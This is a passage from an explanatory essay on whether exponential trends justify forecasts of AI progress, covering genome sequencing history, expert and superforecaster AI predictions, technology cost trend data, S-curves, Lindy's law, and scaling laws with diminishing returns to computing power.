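The sequencing record fits this story only loosely. In mid-1998 the public laboratories had finished a few per cent of the sequence. They passed one billion letters in November 1999 and two billion in March 2000, and in June 2000 they announced a draft covering about 90% of the genome. Yearly doubling from 5% in mid-1998 would have reached only 20% by June 2000, although a draft is easier to produce than finished sequence.

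The early percentage was low partly by design. The project spent its first years mapping chromosomes, sequencing smaller genomes and making the technique cheaper, and it began pilot projects for large-scale human sequencing only in 1996. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years using new automated machines. The public project responded by scheduling its draft earlier and buying many new machines, with extra money from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and the American government.

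The cost of sequencing fell about a hundredfold in the 1990s, or by half every 18 months. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 2.5 times as much sequencing after two years. Output grew far more than that, so larger budgets, more machines and the decision to settle for a draft first probably explain most of the final surge. Competition was a reason for all three. Critics who extrapolated from the early pace were badly wrong, but so was anyone who thought a steady doubling in sequencing per dollar would be enough.

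The end of the project also fits Kurzweil's version poorly. The sequence that the project declared complete in 2003 lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not piece together. With yearly doubling, going from 92% to 100% would have taken about six weeks, but researchers did not finish until 2022, once new machines could read much longer pieces of DNA.

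### What fraction of the way to AGI?

Geneticists could measure progress by counting the letters of DNA they had sequenced, but AI researchers have no comparable measure. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers he knew how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, with no change of pace. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The research group AI Impacts applied the same method to Hanson's answers and to a larger survey from 2016.

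| Respondents | Years to human-level AI by linear extension |
|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 |

The method's results therefore depend heavily on who answers. The method also assumes a steady pace of progress, but 67% of respondents in 2016 and 44% of Hanson's respondents said that progress was accelerating.

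A deeper difficulty is that "5% of the way" can refer to the amount reached or to the number of doublings completed. Suppose $1 grows by 10% a year. It becomes $1 billion after 217 years and $10 billion after 241. In year 217 the saver has 10% of the $10 billion but has completed 90% of the doublings needed to reach it. Extending the 10% in a straight line predicts a total wait of more than 2,000 years, while extending the 90% gives the right answer.

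An AI researcher who says "5%" could mean a share of the final amount needed or a share of the doublings needed to reach it. In the 20 years before Hanson's survey, the computing power available to AI researchers doubled every two years, growing about a thousandfold. If 5% was a share of the final amount, the remaining 20-fold gap would have taken 4.3 doublings, or less than nine years, bringing human-level AI by about 2021. If it was a share of the doublings, nearly 400 years remained. The first, exponential reading has already proved too optimistic, so we can't assume it is correct by default.

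Critics of Hanson's forecast argue that the linear reading leads to an absurd result. If computing power grew for another 372 years at its historical pace, and spending on it kept up with the world economy, the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 10^53. Starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that means about 10^76 operations. Davidson estimates that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed 10^41, and evolution produced human intelligence. The critics conclude that researchers' sense of progress must speed up as they approach the goal. They point out that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan, yet few people would rate a chimpanzee-level AI as 90% of the way to a human.

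The argument works only if computing power can make up for missing ideas, a point on which McCarthy and Moravec disagreed. If ideas arrive at a steady rate whatever the hardware, it makes sense to count years. But Hanson can't easily give that reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware. He could instead appeal to the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt describes, under which exponential growth in computing yields steady progress. However, a 10^53-fold increase exceeds physical limits, so on that view growth would stop long before the 372 years were over.

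### How forecasters of AI have fared

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% a year later, and the result was 50%. Two papers agree that progress beat expectations but differ on how well experts predicted it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress again in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that experts did even worse than the forecasters.

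The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, also found underestimates in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

These errors are large, but they aren't clear cases of exponential growth bias. A test score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%, and an Olympiad medal is a single event. The forecasters misjudged how quickly new methods would arrive and how much they would help.

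Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, made a different kind of mistake. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a human. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. If the trend since 2019 continued, the best model's horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours.

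Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives Cotra's new guess of more than 100 hours by December. Cotra had extended the exponential correctly and even added a margin, so the earlier forecast seems to have missed because the growth rate changed. That conclusion was tentative because METR's tests had too few long tasks to measure such models well, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

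The Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups about METR's stricter 80% time horizon in spring 2026, when it stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports these median answers:

| Group | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
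| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' answer for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, so they were thinking exponentially over the short term. At that pace the time horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Even a straight line through their own figures would get there in 2028, two years before they expected it, and the public's date is later still. The experts may have foreseen a slowdown or doubted that the tests would last, but exponential growth bias would also produce answers like theirs.

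Longer forecasts have moved in the same direction. In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that this date was 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. Such a large shift within a year suggests that the 2022 answers were not very stable, but it can't show which date is right.

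We still seem to lack experiments on exponential growth bias in judgements about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, but doesn't test the idea. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks, and that using it made their estimates worse. This finding is about current tools, so the same person could overestimate what AI does now and still underestimate its future growth.

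### Overestimates, and what the bias cannot show

Experts have also overestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts his forecast with the later dates most experts give. Early in 2026 the best model METR had measured still failed about half of five-hour software tasks. But official forecasts of solar power have been too low for years, so forecasters have erred in both directions.

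Someone who can't picture thirty doublings will wrongly dismiss a goal that thirty doublings would reach. Doing the calculation instead of trusting intuition corrects this mistake. But the calculation assumes that growth continues, and so do the experiments. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited".

The coronavirus shows why that condition matters. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by mid-April and more cases than Americans by early May. The actual mid-April figure was under 700,000, after lockdowns and changes in behaviour had slowed the spread. An estimate of 640,000, which would have counted as ten times too low in the experiments, would have been about right.

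Advocates of the argument from exponential growth sometimes mistake a disagreement about which curve fits the data for a failure to grasp exponentials. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Its example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which argues that METR's data fit an S-curve already past its inflection point. The foundation notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released models the same day that kept to the exponential trend. Those results count against the S-curve, but exponential blindness is a poor explanation for the paper's conclusion, because Ge and colleagues fitted a curve to data rather than judging it by eye, and their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

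## Do exponential trends last, and can one tell when they will flatten?

Price records for many technologies go back decades, so we can check how well a forecaster would have done by assuming that past trends would continue. Such forecasts have held up fairly well over ten or even twenty years, though with wide margins of error. Predicting when a trend will flatten has proved much harder.

### How well past trends predicted prices

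In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted the formulas to the data up to then and compared the predictions with later costs. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage every year, came a close second to Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units made so far. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that law in 1936.

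The errors grew with the length of the forecast. For household solar electricity, the trend up to 2009 pointed to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 it pointed to 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from a similar set of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages and includes nuclear power, which they left out of their tests because its cost had risen.

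| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (United States) | −8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 17 years |
| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | none (doubles in about 5 years) |

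Exponential improvement is common but rarely fast. The median technology among the 53 became about 7% cheaper a year, which halves its cost in ten years. Only five improved by 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. None of the others improved by more than about 11%. The technologies that improved fastest also improved least steadily from year to year.

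Farmer and Lafond describe each trend as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so one bad year shifts the whole later path. If a forecaster has m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the true average rate from a limited record. The second term is larger than the first when τ is larger than m, that is, when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. With five years of data, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about nine times that of a one-year forecast. If the forecaster knew the true rate, the ratio would be about four and a half.

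The two economists checked this with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only five yearly changes in cost. Once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs, the errors grew with time much as the formula predicts. Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. In the longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted, but the evidence for this is weak because few records were long enough.

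They then applied the model to solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their formula gives a median of about 15 cents for 2030, a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.20, and a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013. So even with 33 years of data, the price 17 years ahead is uncertain by a factor of about eight in either direction.

### Trend lines against expert judgement

Critics of extrapolation often recommend asking experts who understand the technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert forecasts and trend models against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

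Both methods underestimated progress in most cases. The researchers suspect that government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, Way and Meng add that the forecasts covered ten years at most and that some of the experts' ranges included the actual outcome.

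Experts' forecasts may be too cautious partly for social reasons. Gambhir, an energy researcher, said in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power has already had one. Wind experts changed their forecasts when they saw costs fall. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, in 2020 they predicted future costs half as high as they had predicted five years earlier. But experts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

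Trend models also don't work for a new technology, because it has no trend to extend yet. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) recommends a compromise that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. Because experts seem to be better at describing a technology than at predicting its price, they ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site. They then look up how fast technologies of that type have improved in the past. When they tested the method on wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the real costs.

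### The missing failures

These databases contain few failures. Nagy and colleagues took every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both price and production, which excludes any product withdrawn after three years. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time would have seen only the early part of that record and might have bet on some of those 13. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results change little when they include or leave out different data. That supports their estimates of forecast errors for established technologies, but it doesn't show how many promising technologies become established.

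Many of the records also end early. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and the chemical data stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972. The database therefore can't show whether any of those trends broke when the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the chemical industry's main raw material.

The choice of famous examples is even more selective. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* points out that economists count computer chips among the "general purpose technologies" partly because chips improved rapidly for decades. Anyone who studies how long such technologies keep improving has therefore already selected the long-lived ones. The same paper finds that *MIT Technology Review*, which publishes yearly lists of coming breakthroughs, picked them poorly. The favourable record of trend forecasts thus applies to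 technologies that have already improved for a decade or so. A trend only a few years old belongs to a larger group with a worse and less studied record.

### Why trends stop

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, calls careless extrapolation "exponentialism" in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). One of his examples is Apple's iPod. For $400 or less, a buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Brooks used to show these figures to the laboratory's sponsors, extend them by a few years and ask what people would do with all that memory. If storage had kept doubling every year after 2007, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone on sale that year had 256, and it cost far more than $400.

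Brooks explains that growth in storage capacity collapsed mainly because of a lack of demand rather than physical limits. Once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, buyers had no use for more, so manufacturers had no reason to provide it.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives another example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). Aircraft speed records rose through three or four generations of engines, with a better one replacing each that reached its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, which is still the record for jets, and nobody had enough commercial or political reason to pay for the next. Engineers knew how to go faster, since the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had flown at twice that speed in 1967.

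Moore's law ran into physical limits more directly. As the parts of a chip shrink, they hold fewer electrons, until quantum effects make it hard to tell whether a charge is present. Cost mattered here too. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. That is a thousandfold increase over 40 years, which manufacturers can afford only if sales also grow enormously.

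Moore's law, a popular example of an exponential that kept going, also shows that extrapolating a trend can give the wrong answer even when the trend lasts. According to Brooks, its doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two. Someone in 1975 who expected yearly doubling to continue for 40 years would have predicted about a million times as many components per chip as doubling every two years would produce.

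We can sometimes calculate physical limits decades ahead, because we know the size of an atom and the speed of light. Economic limits depend on what people will want and pay for, so they can arrive with little warning, as the iPod's did. They can also arrive long before the physical limits.

Wright's law suggests another way for a trend to fade. If costs fall because people make more of something, rather than because time passes, the decline will slow when production growth slows. Wright's law and Moore's law give nearly the same forecasts only because production in almost all the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied also grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate, and that when one law misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction.

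Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20%, and that total production doubles every three years. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, in line with a generalised Moore's law. Now suppose yearly production stops growing and holds steady. The next doubling of the total takes 4.3 years, the one after it 8.7 years and the third more than 17, so the cost no longer falls exponentially over time. Few technologies in the databases have gone through such a halt in growth, so we can't use the records to estimate how often one would break a trend.

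### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Critics of AI forecasts often object that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, because nothing in a finite world can double forever. They are right, but this matters only if growth levels off before reaching the goal, such as AGI. A critic therefore has to estimate where growth will level off, and the early part of the curve contains almost no information about that.

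The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, shows why. If a quantity y has a ceiling L, it grows at the rate

k × (1 − y/L)

While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential at the rate k. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Now compare the curve with the pure exponential it started on. At a point n doublings before the inflection point, counted at the original pace, the logistic curve has fallen short of the exponential by

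1/(1 + 2^n)

On a logistic curve, this shortfall happens to equal the share of the ceiling already reached.

| Doublings left before the inflection point | Shortfall from the exponential | Ceiling, as a multiple of the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,025 |
| 5 | 3% | 33 |
| 3 | 11% | 9 |
| 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |

Real data are much noisier than this. In Farmer and Lafond's records, the yearly change in the cost of a transistor typically differed from its average by about a quarter. A forecaster could easily miss an 11% shortfall in data this noisy, even though the quantity could grow only ninefold more before it hit the ceiling. A quantity that doubles every year would reach the inflection point about three years later.

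*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that noise is not the only obstacle to predicting where growth will level off. The logistic formula assumes that growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, but there is no reason a real process should follow that rule. In the paper's example, a quantity grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before that point, the curve is identical whether the ceiling is 10 or 10 million, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. Early data determine the growth rate but give little information about the ceiling, and the reverse is true after the inflection point.

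S-curves fitted to early data tend to place the inflection point too close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve at successive dates, the predicted inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real one arrived. A small dip in the latest figures is enough to make a slowdown seem to have begun.

Forecasts of "peak oil" had this problem for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak around then, although shale oil later pushed it higher. The world peak did not come, and forecasters kept predicting that it was near. A more elaborate model of COVID-19, published in July 2020, predicted a peak in late October of that year and a worldwide total of 14 million infections. Recorded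 cases eventually passed ten times that figure.

S-curves fitted after growth has flattened match the data very well, which helps explain why people trust the method. But its failures on early data don't support a forecast of unlimited growth either. A pure exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, and early data can't establish an infinite ceiling any more than a low one. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from outside the curve. In an epidemic, it comes from the size of the population and how people behave.

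### How S-curves add up to a long exponential

Even a correct prediction that a technology will reach its ceiling may be of little help in predicting the larger trend. Suppose that each generation of a technology improves tenfold before levelling off, and that a new generation takes over every five years. After twenty years, performance has risen 10,000-fold. Each generation follows an S-curve, but on a logarithmic scale the whole sequence looks like a slightly wavy straight line with a doubling time of 18 months.

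*The real cost of sequencing* explains Moore's law this way, and also Kryder's law, the roughly yearly doubling of the data that fits on a given area of hard disk. Kurzweil relied on this process when he expected something new to replace the chip.

For growth to stay exponential, however, each successor has to arrive on time and multiply performance by about the same factor as before. If one successor in the example takes fifteen years to arrive instead of five, performance will plateau for ten years. If each generation adds only as much as the first one did, instead of multiplying performance, growth becomes linear. Successive generations of aircraft engines kept up the exponential pattern for decades, and then it stopped.

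Specialists are well placed to see the limits of the current generation of a technology, but its replacement may not have been invented yet, so they can easily underestimate how long the overall trend will last. People who look back at a long exponential make the opposite mistake. They see that a successor arrived every time, and they may forget that they are looking at this trend because it lasted.

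Growth in a broad measure, such as calculations per dollar, can continue after any one technology stops improving, while growth in a narrow one, such as the storage in a $400 iPod, depends on a single product. Believers who cite a broad trend therefore often have a stronger case, as long as solving the problem depends on that broad quantity.

### Forecasts that called the turn too early

In his essay, Alexander replies to people who answer any chart of AI progress by saying that exponentials become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but objects that this needn't happen just when someone is analysing the data. He gives examples of forecasters who repeatedly predicted that a trend would flatten while it continued.

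The United Nations repeatedly projected that the fall in birth rates would slow, but in country after country it continued at the same pace. Alexander accepts that the fall has to end at some point and thinks it may have done so recently in South Korea, though not yet in Chile or Colombia. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted in its yearly outlook that the growth of solar power would level off, but installations kept growing. Among these examples, Alexander gives first place to the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons, which the next models exceeded.

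These cases show that even well-staffed institutions have repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would flatten. They don't show how common this error is, because Alexander picked them to make that point, and someone else could list cases like the iPod, where growth did flatten. The more systematic evidence is mixed. Meng and colleagues found that even trend models expected too little progress in energy, and *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many forecasts for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. But Farmer and Lafond, who studied many more technologies, found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead and slightly too much optimism in longer ones.

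The birth-rate example also supports both sides. The fall in births that the United Nations underestimated is why the world's population stopped growing exponentially. Forecasters were right if they trusted the trend in births but wrong if they trusted the older trend in population. Advice to trust the trend is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which trend.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

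Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For anyone who doesn't, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a trend can be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two more years.

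The figure follows from a simple formula. If something has lasted for a years, the rule gives

chance that it lasts at least s more years = a/(a + s)

For a = 7 and s = 2 this is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that the trend ends sooner is 22%. The chance that it lasts another seven years is one half.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of prediction famous. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he reasoned that he was probably not seeing it at a special moment in its history. That gave a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

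Caves objects in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how old the Wall is. Once Gott knew its age, he had learned only that it hadn't fallen in its first eight years. His expectations should then depend on what he already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula is right only if the risk of ending in any year is about one divided by the age in years, which is about one in seven for a seven-year-old trend and one in 70 for a 70-year-old trend. Caves gives the counterexample of an excited atom, which is equally likely to decay in the next minute however long it has been excited.

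Still, a risk that falls with age is more plausible than it may sound. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the rule can work even if a trend doesn't become sturdier. Suppose each trend has a constant risk of ending, but we don't know how large it is. Trends with a high risk tend to end early, so if one has survived for seven years, its risk is probably low. If we start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the chance of surviving from year seven to year nine is exactly 7/9. The effect can appear even when things become more fragile with time.

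The rule is also less definite than the single figure of 22% suggests, because "about as long again" can refer to either the median or the average remaining life. Alexander first states the rule in terms of the average, then calculates with the median. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond age t is proportional to 1/t^c. The average remaining life is then the current age divided by c − 1. Alexander's 22% requires c = 1, for which the average is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) proves that an average remaining life proportional to age requires c to be greater than 1. For the average to equal the current age, c has to be 2, which raises the chance of ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

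The starting date makes an even larger difference. The table uses Alexander's version of the formula and changes only that date.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first models trained to reason at length before answering | 2 years | 50% | 83% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| 2012, breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% | 42% |
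| 1965, Moore's article | 61 years | 3% | 14% |

Choosing a row requires deciding which developments belong to the same trend. That means judging what drives progress, and the rule was supposed to work without that knowledge. People also tend to argue about a trend once it has become spectacular, so they rarely apply the rule at a random moment.

Also, the rule covers any change in a trend's shape, as Alexander says at one point, and that includes speeding up. Cotra's forecast for 2026 seems to have failed because the trend sped up. The 22% is therefore not the chance that AI progress will stall.

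Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who are sure that a trend will stop short of some level, asking them either to model the process or to explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. People who are sure that the trend will reach that level should justify their confidence in the same way, because Lindy's law makes long continuations unlikely. For a seven-year-old trend, it gives a 78% probability of at least two more years of growth, but only 19% for at least thirty more.

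## Does more computing power mean equal progress on the problem?

Exponential growth helps with a problem only if more of the growing quantity brings a solution nearer. In AI, that quantity is usually computing power. Many sceptics accept that computers will keep getting faster but argue that each doubling achieves little, because exponential growth in computing has so far produced only slow, steady improvement in what computers can do.

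### Chess ratings and computing power

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten responded to predictions of a technological singularity, a time when machine intelligence would grow explosively, in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he roughly estimated that computing power had doubled 33 times in fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase. He pointed out that people had not become ten billion times happier, because it is hard to turn computing power into the things they value.

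His example from AI is chess. Under the Elo system, the standard measure of chess skill, a player should score about 64% against any opponent rated 100 points lower, with a draw counting as half a win. The ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, while computer speed and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially.

Chess programs help explain why more computing power doesn't always mean equal progress. A program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences multiplies at every turn. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. A computer ten times faster can therefore look only one turn further ahead in the same time. Brute-force code-breaking is similar, because the number of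 possible keys multiplies with each added digit.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in five fields. They collected records of performance and computing power, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing power.

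| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation in performance that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
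| Finding oil offshore (BP) | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Within each row of the table, equal gains require multiplying computing power by the same factor. For example, the average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the American weather agency's computing power grew by about half each year. If the trend in the table held and computing power kept growing at that rate, cutting the error to 1°F would take another 34 years and a millionfold increase in computing power.

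The evidence is uneven. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but could work out the computing power for only five. They had planned to study four oil companies, but two had too little data and a third had success rates that jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. BP's success rate can't keep rising by 43 points, because three such gains would take it past 100%.

Newer programs run on faster computers and also use better algorithms, so fitting a line to performance against computing power overstates how much of the progress came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing power. They also cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed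 far more computing power to do that a few years later.

Still, more computing power does help. Engineers in these fields test this directly, for example by running a one-hour weather calculation for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Deep Blue's designers expected 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the 242 in the table.

### Scaling laws

AI developers have measured the returns to computing power more precisely. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that relate this loss to the resources used in training. For computing power C, the law is approximately

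loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11% whatever the starting point. The table starts with a loss of 6, near the top of OpenAI's graph. The table's last row extends the formula far beyond the original data.

| Computing power, as a multiple of the start | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 |
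| 1 million | 3.0 |
| 1 trillion | 1.5 |

Each halving of the loss takes 20 doublings of computing power, or about a millionfold increase. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the computing power required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the computation it requires grows that steeply. Ord adds that the later Chinchilla study found slightly worse returns than a power law would give.

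Ord finds the same pattern in the models. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much computing power as the one before. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, it published a chart showing accuracy in a mathematics contest rising in a straight line against computing power on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the computing power by the same factor.

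Progress per unit of computing power can be poor while progress per year is fast, and Ord does not conclude that AI progress has been slow. He uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind leading models grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed about threefold a year. Together these were equivalent to computing power growing about twelvefold a year, which produces a millionfold increase in between five and six years, compared with ten years from hardware and spending alone.

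According to Ord, the scaling laws impressed people such as Amodei because AI companies could still increase their spending a lot, and the possible rewards were enormous. But there is a limit to how much they can spend. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of the error needs a millionfold increase in computing power, and that after two halvings, a third would probably be "game over".

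The scaling laws describe particular ways of building AI, and a different method could have a better exponent. Ord points to the human mind, which reaches general intelligence without reading the whole Internet. The laws also describe prediction error, and nobody knows what level of error would correspond to AGI.

### Could machine intelligence grow explosively?

Felten and others use diminishing returns mainly to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a superior successor, which would do the same. Felten supposes instead that designing machines is like playing chess, and that a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. By time T, its intelligence would then have grown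 roughly in proportion to T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He thinks this is plausible but says we can't know.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the results of Thompson and colleagues for the same purpose. He argues that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance. He adds that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. He finds this implausible and asks anyone who believes it to explain what kind of intelligence they mean.

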